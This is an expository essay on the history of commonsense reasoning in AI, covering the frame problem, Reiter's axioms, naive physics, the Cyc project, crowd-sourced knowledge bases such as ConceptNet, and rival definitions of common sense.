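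Preferring late changes also gives bad answers to other questions. If you park your car in the morning and find it gone in the evening, you have no reason to conclude that it was stolen just before you returned. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years had passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to doubt that the gun was still loaded. In their 1989 paper *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg remarked on the "flurry of responses" to the problem and proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

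### Reiter's answer

The answer that many researchers settled on was simpler, and it came from Reiter in 1991. For each fact that can change, the author writes one axiom, called a successor-state axiom, that gives all the ways the fact can become true or stop being true. With an action of unloading added, the shooting story needs two:

loaded(result(a,s)) ⇔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

alive(result(a,s)) ⇔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

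The gun is loaded after an action if and only if either the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. The person is alive after an action if and only if the person was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. The gun is loaded after the loading, and it is still loaded after the wait because waiting is not unloading. The shot therefore kills the person. The rules allow only this outcome, and ordinary deduction is enough to derive it.

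The household robot now needs about 1,000 axioms, one for each fact, instead of 99,500 statements of what stays the same. Some later planning programs did not need this reduction, because the number of statements had mainly been a problem for the people who had to write them. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) describes planners that generate the statements automatically for every action and moment, then pass them to a solver that can often handle millions of elementary facts.

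Reiter's axioms are a good solution, but they shift the jump to a conclusion onto their author, who has to assume that the list of causes is complete. To tell the program that a soaking ruins the powder, someone has to change the axiom for "loaded", whereas they could simply have added a fact about penguins. The qualification problem also remains, because somebody still has to decide what can stop a gun from firing. Davis and Marcus list the conditions under which methods of this kind are well established: events happen one at a time, each has a definite outcome, nothing changes without an event, there is one actor, and that actor knows everything relevant. Everyday settings such as kitchens rarely meet any of these conditions for long. Researchers have since relaxed each condition to some extent.

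### Naive physics and the egg

Hayes thought that researchers were spending too much effort on tiny examples. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978 proposed writing down, in logic or something like it, everything ordinary people understand about the everyday physical world, including objects, liquids, support and motion. The theory would be reasonably detailed and use a single framework, with many facts for each concept, because a concept with only one or two facts could mean almost anything. Hayes wanted nobody to write a program using the theory until it was largely complete, since the shortcuts needed to get a program running would spoil it. A committee would divide the work into clusters of related ideas, such as liquids or measuring scales, and meet occasionally to fit the pieces together.

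Hayes wrote a detailed study of liquids himself, but the committee never met. Twenty years later, only about a dozen researchers had done work like what he had asked for. McCarthy agreed with Hayes about logic but thought he had chosen the wrong foundation. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, written in autumn 1986, McCarthy objects that describing everything as tubes through space and time gets in the way of most everyday reasoning. He adds that such reasoning differs from a physicist's because people have no clear boundary around what they are thinking about, no measurements, no precise theory, and no ability to do the calculations even if they had the rest.

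In the late 1990s researchers tried a more modest plan of setting one another medium-sized problems. In one proposed by Davis, a cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart, and lets the contents fall in. A solution had to show why this works, and preferably what would happen if the cook did something slightly different, such as using a hard-boiled egg, a paper bowl, or an upside-down bowl. Davis regarded such variations as the real test of understanding, because a program can store a ready-made explanation of a single case.

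Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published a solution between 1998 and 2004. They derived what any child expects, that the egg ends up in the bowl, but they needed pages of axioms about things like containers, impacts and falling, and they covered only some of the variations. They also used different notations, so nobody could simply combine the solutions into the kind of theory Hayes had imagined. The exercise showed that logic can express this sort of knowledge, but the amount of work was discouraging, since even a kitchen contains many other things to describe.

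### The critics

Marvin Minsky, once McCarthy's partner at MIT, had stopped believing in the logical approach long before. In a 1975 paper he proposed that people understand a situation by recalling a stored description of that type of situation, which he called a frame. The frame for a child's birthday party, for example, has places for the host, the presents and the cake. Many places start with a usual value, which the person replaces as soon as they notice something different. Minsky complained that logic is monotonic, and he doubted that an intelligent system needs to be consistent.

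McCarthy took the complaint about monotonicity seriously and developed circumscription partly in response, but it did not satisfy Minsky. According to *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), a draft in McCarthy's files, Minsky repeated in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that logic, even nonmonotonic logic, was unsuitable for common sense. He used birds as his example, which the draft sets out to treat by circumscription. Frames and nonmonotonic logic have much in common, since a frame's usual values are defaults that evidence can override. Their proponents disagree more about whether anyone should first work out exactly what a collection of defaults implies.

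McDermott's criticism was more damaging because he had supported McCarthy's approach. "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) criticizes the plan to write down what people know before building any program to use it. That plan requires a way to check whether the written sentences are the right ones. Researchers can do this by checking what follows from them, but only if much of thinking is deduction. McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is guessing at a cause. McDermott thought that without deduction as a check, researchers had to write programs and see what they did.

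*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), another draft from McCarthy's files, replies that it matters less whether people deduce something than whether a machine could usefully do so. A person who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Since Euclid, this has also been a theorem, which helps anyone building a machine to reason about shapes. The draft adds that turning a new part of the world into mathematics takes years of slow work, and that everyday physics will too. This is a fair defence of logic as a long-term project. But geometry gets an enormous number of consequences from a handful of axioms, whereas the egg problem needed pages of axioms for one consequence, so everyday physics will probably never be much like geometry.

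McCarthy concedes more in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*. He accepts that explaining the soda cup takes something besides deduction, though he thinks it takes deduction too. He also accepts that people need other kinds of reasoning to decide whether a simplified picture of a situation is good enough to plan with. But he reports that his group had already solved the shooting problem in two different ways within a few months, and he challenges critics to find a method that is much better and "isn't just logic in disguise".

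Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had been too gentle. They compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but hopes someone will find a mistake in the argument. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987), who had invented a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely agreed with McDermott's observations but thought he was too gloomy about their implications.

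Davis judges that logic lost its place in AI technology because programs that learn from large collections of text were so successful, and that Minsky's and McDermott's arguments had little to do with it. Neither of them had predicted or welcomed this success. The people who answered McCarthy's challenge had mostly not taken part in the debate.

### Probability instead of logic

Another group of critics agreed that reasoners need to take conclusions back, but argued that probability theory had always allowed it. Suppose that of 100 birds, 90 fly, and that five of the other ten are penguins. The probability that a randomly chosen bird flies is 0.9, but it drops to 0 if the bird is a penguin. No special rule is needed, because new information can raise or lower a probability by almost any amount. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026)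 gives the example of "Tim can fly", which is implausible at first, becomes more plausible when you learn that Tim is a bird, and becomes less plausible again when you learn that Tim is sick. Probability also provides degrees of belief, which matter when an action is risky, whereas circumscription treats a bird that probably flies and a bridge that will probably hold in the same way.

McCarthy and Hayes had objected in 1969 that people rarely have the information needed to assign probabilities. McCarthy later added a better objection, that people who hear the missionaries puzzle don't think of a bridge, or of a sea monster that might swallow the boat, and so never judge how likely either is. People need a short list of possibilities before they can assign probabilities, and McCarthy thought that producing one took nonmonotonic reasoning. Davis also points out that "typically" does not always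 mean "usually". People readily assume that a bird lives in a tree, though it is not clear that most birds do, given how many chickens there are.

Probabilistic reasoning can also require a lot of storage and computation. Assigning a probability to every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts takes 2<sup>30</sup> numbers, over a billion. Researchers have found compact ways to represent such tables, but Peharz notes that exact calculation is still intractable in the worst case for almost all kinds of probabilistic model. The exceptions, including the ones Peharz works on, are faster because their structure is restricted.

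The complaint about missing numbers is much weaker now that programs estimate them from data. McCarthy's point about the short list remains strong, and it is close to Bar-Hillel's 1958 question about how a machine would find the facts that matter.

### What logic achieved

Davis and Marcus name four areas in which researchers have made substantial progress on commonsense reasoning, nearly all of it using the methods described here or closely related ones.

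The simplest kind of commonsense reasoning is taxonomy, or reasoning about categories. Lassie is a dog, dogs are mammals and mammals are furry, so Lassie is furry. Programs do this easily and on a large scale, and medicine and genetics have large taxonomies. It works best where categories have clear boundaries and nest inside one another, as those of animals do. Galileo was a physicist, an astronomer, a native of Pisa and a person charged with heresy, and it is not obvious which of these are categories and which are just facts about him. Defining "event", "process" and "incident" for a theory of stories is even harder.

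Researchers have made the most progress on reasoning about time. If Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, then Mozart died first. A program can infer this by adding two inequalities, because the year of a death is the year of birth plus the age at death, and both are smaller for Mozart. Most inferences about time need only simple arithmetic like this, and Davis considers time the only everyday subject whose representation is close to a solved problem. Extracting times from ordinary writing was harder, because writers often leave them for the reader to infer. In 2015 programs could not reliably date the events in a news story.

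In the theory of action and change, work that began with the frame problem led to practical planning programs, including some for robots. It lacks a way to connect descriptions of the same activity at different levels. Davis and Marcus imagine someone cooking for a partner's parents. The cook is simultaneously getting to know the family, making pasta, chopping a zucchini and lowering a knife at about a foot per second. Nobody had a good theory of how an accident such as cutting off a fingertip would affect the evening at every level.

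Qualitative reasoning deals with quantities when you know which way they are changing but not by how much. If the gas in a closed container gets hotter, its pressure rises. If there are fewer foxes, fewer rabbits die, at least for a while. Johan de Kleer developed an early version in 1975 to analyse an object on a roller coaster, and engineers have since used the method to find faults in the electrical systems of cars. The method handles shape badly. Anyone can see that a basketball rolls smoothly in every direction and that an American football does not roll smoothly end over end, but to work this out a program has to consider all three dimensions together, which takes more than knowing whether each quantity rises or falls.

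Language models take in rules with exceptions without this machinery, and fairly often apply them correctly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference from the nonmonotonic literature, including Tweety the penguin and Nixon the Quaker. Several of the best models did well on many of the patterns, but most models either failed to separate reasonable conclusions from those that must be true, or treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly". Among the models that scored above 75%, accuracy fell by about 11% on average when they had to reason step by step before answering. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

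Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one pattern, the premises are that adults have driving licences and that Mary has none, and the expected answer is that one can tentatively infer that Mary is not an adult. Many sensible people would reject that inference because they know how many adults do not drive. Kirkpatrick and Sterken deliberately test reasoning from the stated premises alone, but a model that answers "no" may be using the everyday knowledge that McCarthy wanted machines to have.

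## Could common sense be collected as a list of facts?

In 1984, six years after Hayes's manifesto, Doug Lenat started a much bigger and less tidy project called Cyc, from "encyclopedia". He wanted people to write down by hand everything an adult takes for granted, about shopping, illness and lying as well as liquids and falling objects. He ran Cyc first at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, and from the end of 1994 at his own company, Cycorp.

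### Why Lenat wanted millions of facts

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) begins with the expert systems of the time, programs that applied rules supplied by specialists. A medical program might have a rule that if the doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, it should conclude that the patient has x. The rule fails when a patient lies. A programmer can list subjects that people lie about, such as drug use, but the list will have gaps and go out of date. The program contains no information about what a patient or a question is, so it can't work out the exceptions.

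Cyc was supposed to work out the exceptions to a rule that relies on a patient's answers. Someone would tell it that interviewing a patient is a kind of asking. It would already contain the general requirements for communicating (the listener understands and the speaker wants to tell) and for remembering (the memory is accurate). By negating each requirement, Cyc could list ways for the rule to fail. For example, the patient might not have understood the question, might not have wanted to answer truthfully, or might have misremembered. Nobody would have to enter these exceptions separately for medicine.

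This is a good reply to part of the qualification problem, but the problem remains. Lenat and his co-authors noted that the patient might also be deaf, or the room noisy, and that the program could keep producing less and less likely exceptions.

Lenat also argued that a program that knows almost nothing can hardly learn, because people take in something new by comparing it with something they already know. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) describes a vicious circle in which a program needs to know the sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens to understand "the box is in the pen", but can't learn such things by reading until it can understand sentences like that one. He planned to enter about a million facts by hand, after which Cyc would start learning by reading in the mid-1990s. He began "knowing we had little chance of success", but saw no alternative. Language models later provided one by learning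 to handle such sentences without starting from hand-written facts.

### Four hundred encyclopedia articles

Lenat's team planned to take about 400 articles, each of a different type, from a one-volume desk encyclopedia and encode both their content and what their writers assumed readers knew. Between 10 and 50 less specialized workers would then add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying the closest existing entry and editing it. The entry for Britannia metal, for example, could start as a copy of the one for pewter. At a paragraph per person per day, the team expected this to take about 150 person-years.

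The team started with three sentences about coke, the fuel. The writer had explained that coke is hard, gray and porous, that it remains after coal is heated without air, and that people use it to extract metals, but had not bothered to say that half a lump of coke is still coke, or that nobody would make it unless it was worth more than the coal. The team was surprised by how much of the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

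McCarthy gave them a harder example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. The second inference depends on Napoleon's fame, since readers would not expect Wellington to hear that Napoleon's barber had died. To support it, the team entered facts about how news of famous people spreads, and then about why people like to pass news on.

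In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new commonsense entries. The Cyc team guessed that this would fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. The project depended on that guess, because the work would not end unless new articles began to need fewer new entries. But Davis and Marcus report that the team seems to have silently abandoned the 400 articles early on, so the public never learned whether the guess was right.

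Later, Cyc's staff looked for missing knowledge in random pieces of text. If someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but changing "head" to "roof" makes it refer to the barn. To work this out, Cyc needs the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Staff then generalized each fact as far as they could, in this case to "animals have heads", and added that an animal normally has only one head and keeps it for life.

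### A rule and an inference

Cyc at first stored its knowledge in frames, much like Minsky's. These were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what one country believes another wants. By the late 1980s the project had moved to CycL, a language based on formal logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain this kind of reasoning using ordinary logical notation. In that notation, "people love their children" is

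(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x,y)) ⇒ loves(x,y))

One of the program's rules is that every person loves their children. The program can use this rule and five others to answer whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step.

1. It assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction.
2. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
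3. People who see something happen know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has taken a step.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.
6. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes.

If someone asks why, the program can show these steps. The answer is still only plausible, because five of the six rules are usually true rather than always true. If each of the five held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only about 77% of the time.

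Cyc's designers originally gave every statement a number for how certain it was. They dropped the numbers because dozens of people were making them up, sometimes adjusting a distant decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc now treats nearly everything as true by default. It collects arguments for and against an answer and generally gives more weight to the more specific ones. For example, suppose most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he mainly speaks Basque.

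Cyc also separates statements into contexts called microtheories. One of Lenat's examples of a commonsense fact is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is wrong during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can't see the noses either. Each microtheory has its own assumptions, such as sufficient light, so nobody has to repeat them in every rule. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and still answer that there are none in the real world.

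### What forty years of work produced

Cyc's makers and outside writers have published figures for its size that do not all measure the same thing. The 2023 figures below come from Lenat and Marcus, and the OpenCyc and ResearchCyc figures come from Davis and Marcus. OpenCyc was a free public version, and ResearchCyc was a larger one that researchers could license.

| Date | Size | Labor |
|---|---|---|
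| 1995 | About 1 million hand-written statements, 100,000 concepts | About 100 person-years |
| 2012, OpenCyc 4.0 | 2,039,000 facts, mostly about categories; 239,000 concepts | Not given |
| 2015, ResearchCyc | 5 million facts, 500,000 concepts | Not given |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of hand-written statements | About 2,000 person-years |

Cycorp puts spending on Cyc at $100 million over roughly the first decade and at "hundreds of millions" over more than three decades. Liu (2025), in a critical history of the project, puts total spending at about $200 million and the number of statements collected at about 30 million.

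By Liu's figure, each person-year produced about 15,000 statements over the whole project, compared with about 10,000 up to 1995. That is a small improvement for a system that was supposed to learn faster the more it knew. The comparison is rough because the labor includes programming. Lenat also called the number of statements a red herring. One good rule can replace many facts, as McCarthy's rule about driving does. Cyc's staff gave it the biologists' classification of living things and a rule that two groups do not overlap unless one is part of the other. That saved them from entering roughly a hundred million statements of the form "no moose is a mouse".

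The project also kept taking longer than its leaders expected. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that it might be finished in five years. In 1995 Lenat thought Cyc was approaching the point where it could learn by reading. In 2023 staff were still checking every rule by hand, and Lenat and Marcus reported that larger teams had generally got less done.

Cyc did find practical uses. A prototype in the 1990s checked personnel records for violations of common sense, such as an employee listed as hired before they were born. In a later project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, researchers had found statistical links between patients' mutations and diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain took ten or so steps to get from a mutation to early osteoporosis, and predicted that the patient would also have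 slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check. But this is mostly specialist biology, and it isn't clear how much the success depended on common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that people smile when they are happy.

Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on his paper with Marcus. Cycorp has carried on, and on its website it offers Cyc to businesses for running hospitals and supply chains.

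### What outsiders could find out

In 2015 Davis and Marcus complained that nobody outside the project could tell what Cyc had achieved. They said it had published "astonishingly little" in its first fifteen years and not much more since. Several organizations had evaluated Cyc privately, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Davis and Marcus found few published examples of Cyc doing commonsense reasoning, and could not tell how much of its content was common sense rather than material for particular customers, such as medical records. They wanted a systematic evaluation because even a bad result would at least let researchers stop worrying that they were duplicating Cyc's work.

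Outsiders who tried to use Cyc had mixed experiences. Davis and Marcus quote a 2010 study by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who found more than 20,000 microtheories, or contexts, in ResearchCyc, in places nested 50 levels deep. Some were almost empty, and many of the links between them were redundant. (In 2023 Lenat and Marcus counted about 10,000 named contexts and did not explain the difference.) Contexts were meant to keep each rule with the situations it applied to, but a newcomer first had to find the right context. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, never managed to use Cyc. He still calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), whereas Liu judges that it failed.

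Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc by comparing it with language models. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each fact, and it contains facts that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. Lenat and Marcus propose that Cyc could check a language model's output and generate millions or billions of obvious truths for training one. In return, language models could help translate English into CycL. GPT-3, a model from 2020, briefly amazed the Cyc team with its translation of a sentence about whether you had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, but in the translation the date touched the object.

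Marcus, who had asked for an evaluation in 2015, helped write this defense, but it does not include one. It describes what Cyc can do without measuring how often Cyc is right. The models it criticizes are also old. One of them output that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies. The proposal to combine the two kinds of system still has supporters. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts the criticism of language models, but it describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm", possibly because the system is closed.

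### Cheaper ways to collect facts

Cyc relied on trained staff, but the Open Mind Common Sense project, which began at MIT's Media Lab in 1999, collected facts from the public. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (Herdağdelen and Baroni, 2011) reports that more than 16,000 people contributed over 700,000 facts in English. The project stored each one as two concepts joined by a relation, such as (apple, AtLocation, apple tree). Some entries were meaningless, including (preserve, AtLocation, do what).

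ConceptNet, a free knowledge base that grew out of this project, has the same simple form. It is much easier to use than Cyc, but the form leaves out important distinctions. Davis and Marcus found that "cook" meant a person in one entry and an activity in another, and that both "cook" and "cake" were listed as used to satisfy hunger. A robot that took this literally might serve its owner a human cook as food. A single link also cannot record that a restaurant satisfies the customers' hunger but makes money for the owner.

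Researchers often turn such entries into positions in a mathematical space so that programs can compare them. Shen and Kejriwal (2020), in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, did this with about 4 million entries. Entries about what people or things desire had almost the same positions as entries about what they do not desire. A program that relied only on closeness would confuse the two, although one trained specifically to tell them apart could do so.

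Other projects collected facts automatically from the web. If a page contains the words "pianists such as Yuja Wang", a program can record that Yuja Wang is a pianist. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began collecting facts this way in January 2010. By January 2015 it had 89 million candidate facts and had assigned high confidence to about 2 million of them. Some of its high-confidence entries were wrong. It gave 99.6% confidence to the claim that "Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch" was a scientist, and 90.3% to the claim that illustrations of swollen lymph nodes were a lymph node. In June 2015 it had 9,047 entries under "amphibian" and none under "poem". Most of the recent facts that Davis and Marcus list, such as which city a television station is in, are not common sense, as one would expect from reporting bias.

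Choi's group built ATOMIC, a collection made up largely of if-then statements that crowd workers wrote about everyday events. The statements cover, for example, what someone probably wanted or how others will react. The group trained COMET, the program that explained why Gary stacked kindling, to produce similar statements. COMET can respond to events that nobody entered, which a fixed list can't do. But not all its guesses make sense, and unlike Cyc, it gives no chain of reasoning that would show which ones to trust.

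### Which fact matters, and when a rule fails

A large collection of facts makes Bar-Hillel's question about relevance harder to avoid. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step, nearly all of them useless at any given moment. Cyc therefore mostly draws conclusions only when asked a question. This leaves much of the work of deciding what is relevant to the person asking, who has already decided, for example, that the parent's smile matters. A robot waiter would have to recognize that the cockroach matters without being asked.

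Cyc's staff had to supply methods for using the facts as well as the facts themselves, and they did much of this work by hand too. Cyc had a general program that could in principle use any of its knowledge to answer a question, but more than a million queries in a row that fell back on this program ran out of time. Around 2013 the team quietly turned the program off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, up from 20 in 1989. One looks up what is located inside what, and another balances chemical equations. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the staff ask human experts what shortcuts they use and often write another program.

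Exceptions are similar. Cyc can record that teachers usually sit for much of the day, that gym teachers do not, and that a particular gym teacher does while recovering from an injury. Cyc gives priority to more specific rules, so it gets the right answer as long as someone has entered the exception or Cyc can derive it. A person could easily work out the case without ever having heard of an injured gym teacher.

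The free collections have the same problem with relevance when researchers add them to newer systems. Akasaka and Han (2026), in *When More Is Less*, gave statements from a later version of ATOMIC to three small models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether one object is to the left of another. They chose statements by how closely their wording matched the caption and the objects in the picture. All three models did best with only the closest matches. With looser matches, each model at some point did worse than with no added facts. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

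## How have researchers defined common sense since?

In 1984 McCarthy gave a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence called "What is Common Sense?" In *What is Common Sense?*, McCarthy (1989) recalls being "too dissatisfied" with the address to write it up for publication. This second attempt is a draft that ends after three paragraphs of history and a sentence in which he says he will try to "pin down what common sense is".

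Other researchers have defined common sense, but they disagree about what is essential to it. For example, some start with the ability to decide what to do, and others with knowledge of things too obvious to mention. As a result, their definitions count different knowledge as common sense and favor different research.

### Deciding what to do

Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, survey earlier definitions and quote one by McCarthy that they date to 2002: "Common sense involves certain abilities to decide what to do to achieve goals." McCarthy had already used the same sentence in *Definition of common sense for Kay Mills*, a draft in a file dated March 1984.

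McCarthy later called "the human ability to take facts into account" commonsense reasoning. This definition is about using conclusions, whereas his 1958 definition was about drawing them. He thought that people act partly by rules, such as braking when the car in front suddenly stops, and partly by reasoning from facts. For example, if your car needs repairs, you might work out that you will be without it for several days and should buy food first. After a few repairs you may do this by rule, and McCarthy admitted that it can be hard to tell whether a person is following a rule or reasoning from facts.

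The draft's examples of facts are an odd mixture: London is in the south of England, objects usually make a noise when they collide, firing a handgun leaves a chemical residue on the hand, and Stanford's comprehensive examination in computer science has a section on numerical analysis. Few people know about the examination, but a student who does might decide to study somewhere else. McCarthy's definition covers any fact that can affect a decision, so it includes many facts that are not common knowledge. This fits badly with the draft's remark that the "common" in common sense refers to how much of the knowledge and ability all humans share.

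The definition favors research on actions and their effects, and on recording facts so that a program can use each one for many purposes. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1984) illustrates the second point with the fact that a collision can make noise. Someone who knows this can make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or explain why there wasn't one. They can also predict that a dog will hear an intruder's steps on gravel and will bark. In the expert systems of the time, each rule served one purpose. MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections, could recommend a treatment but could not answer "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?"

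### Facts too obvious to state

Lenat defined commonsense facts by how people would react to hearing them. In a 1995 passage that Do and colleagues quote, he wrote that stating them "to another person, aloud or in print, would likely be confusing ...". One of his examples is "You have to be awake to eat." He added that such facts are unlikely to appear in encyclopedias, even ones for children.

Almost anyone can apply this test, and it explains why Lenat paid people to write facts down even though encyclopedias already existed. But what is obvious depends on the listener, and a two-year-old would not be insulted to hear that the stove is hot. The test also counts endless pointless truths as common sense, such as that a teapot is not a day of the week. And because it only describes a kind of statement, a program could store every such statement and never use one.

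### What most people know

In *ConceptNet*, a paper on the knowledge base of that name, Liu and Singh (2004) wrote that AI researchers use "commonsense" to refer to "the millions of basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". Their examples include the facts that lemons are sour and that you usually have to turn the doorknob to open a door.

Liu and Singh also noted that people usually leave such knowledge out of what they say and write. But their definition does not require this, so it is broader than Lenat's. It includes the fact that the Earth goes around the Sun, because most adults know it, even if they learned it at school. The definition suits a project like Open Mind Common Sense, which relied on volunteers, because people can contribute what they know without training. Liu and Singh's software turned the volunteers' sentences into more than 1.6 million assertions about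 everyday life.

The definition mainly leaves out the ability to use the facts, unless "understandings" covers it. The definition encourages researchers to measure progress by the size of a collection of facts, or by how many questions about those facts a program answers correctly.

### What babies understand

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, focused part of its Machine Common Sense program on a much smaller set of knowledge. Shen and Kejriwal write that this part aimed to build systems that think and learn as children do in their first 18 months. It covered three core domains: objects and how they behave, agents (beings that act on purpose), and places and how to navigate them. This follows the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants start out with a few separate systems of knowledge on which later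 learning builds.

On this view, common sense includes understanding that a toy still exists when someone covers it with a cloth. It leaves out most of what Lenat's staff and the volunteers wrote down, such as facts about lemons, doorknobs and weddings, on the theory that a machine with the right foundation could learn those things for itself, much as a child does. Brachman and Levesque quote the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on a major project in the program, as concluding that people start life with "more content than we thought" and with cleverer ways of learning.

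The case for starting with infants is strongest for robots, which constantly deal with objects and places. It is weaker for knowledge in general, because language models have learned much of what adults know without going through anything like infancy. DARPA did not rely entirely on the idea either, since another part of the same program built a store of knowledge that could answer questions about everyday matters, which is closer to what Liu and Singh had in mind.

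### Using experience to get things done

Brachman and Levesque define common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to achieve "ordinary, practical goals". They use "effective" to exclude someone who knows that ice is slippery and runs across it anyway, "experiential" to emphasize what people learn by living, and "ordinary" and "practical" to exclude things like proving theorems. Kautz (2023), reviewing their book *Machines Like Us*, explains that they consider common sense narrower than rationality, which can involve tasks of any difficulty and any amount of reasoning.

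The book's main example is a driver heading to a store who stops at a light that is still red after five minutes. The light may be broken, so the driver can turn around and cross at the next intersection. But if it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, the street is probably closed for a parade. The driver should find a route that doesn't cross the parade, or go to a similar store somewhere else.

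McCarthy's 1984 draft describes something very similar. When something unexpected interrupts a person's routine, the person says, "I'd better think", starts reasoning from facts, and often realizes only afterwards what the right answer was. Brachman and Levesque instead treat common sense as the quick first attempt, with slower analysis taking over if it fails. They note that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond also placed common sense between intuition and analysis.

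This definition favors research on complete agents with goals and past experience. Brachman and Levesque ask how an agent notices that its routine has failed, how it chooses which knowledge to consult, and when it should give up and try something else. They also ask whether a program should work out everything that follows from what it knows and, if not, what it should leave out. Kautz admires the book but finds its reasoning methods inadequate. A red light has unlimited possible explanations, and Kautz argues that a program needs probabilities to choose among them, because otherwise someone has to write rules to break every tie.

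The definition also fits poorly when people are not trying to achieve anything. A child who understands why Peter Rabbit dropped the onions is using common sense, but has no practical goal beyond enjoying the story. Choi's definition of commonsense intelligence, "the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations and events", covers this case better, but it leaves out deciding what to do, which mattered most to McCarthy.

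### What a community agrees on

Sociologists and some psychologists base their definitions of common sense on agreement. Shen and Kejriwal quote a definition from psychology, "the system of implications shared by the competent users of a language". They also report that DARPA and Wikipedia both defined common sense as a basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things in ways that nearly everyone shares and that one can expect of others "without need for debate". The sociologist Duncan Watts and his colleague Mark Whiting measure agreement by whether people accept a statement and expect others to accept it too.

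This definition resembles Liu and Singh's, but it includes false beliefs that people agree on, which don't count as knowledge. When nearly everyone believed that the Sun went around the Earth, that belief was common sense by this standard. A machine built to match its community would have shared the mistake. That may be useful if the machine has to predict what people will do, but not if it has to navigate a spacecraft.

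Anyone using the definition must also specify a community. Singh's essay *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* refers to "all that ordinary knowledge that people in our society share", which is not the same as what most people in the world know. The difference matters for manners, though hardly for facts about lemons. Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen (2025) divided their benchmark, *mSCoRe*, into two halves. When selecting questions for the general half, they checked whether each one depended only on knowledge "accessible to the general population". The other half covers customs in particular cultures. In one example, a visiting executive wants to give a present to business hosts in Japan, and the suggested behavior is to wrap it in the traditional Japanese style, which most people outside Japan would have to look up.

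### Six statements compared

The table applies the definitions to six statements. McCarthy gave the examples about London and Stanford, and Lenat gave the one about eating. The other verdicts are what each definition's wording seems to imply.

| Statement | McCarthy | Lenat | Liu and Singh | Core domains | Brachman and Levesque | Community agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toy under a cloth still exists. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
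| You have to be awake to eat. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Birds can fly. | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| You should wrap a present for a Japanese host. | Yes | Unclear | No | No | If learned from experience | In Japan |
| London is in the south of England. | Yes | No | Probably not | No | Usually not | In Britain |
| Stanford's computer science examination covers numerical analysis. | Yes | No | No | No | No | At Stanford |

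The toy is the only example that fits all six definitions. Every example fits McCarthy's because it describes an ability, and a person with that ability will use whatever facts they happen to have. London's location doesn't fit Lenat's because any atlas shows it and a visitor might be glad to hear it.

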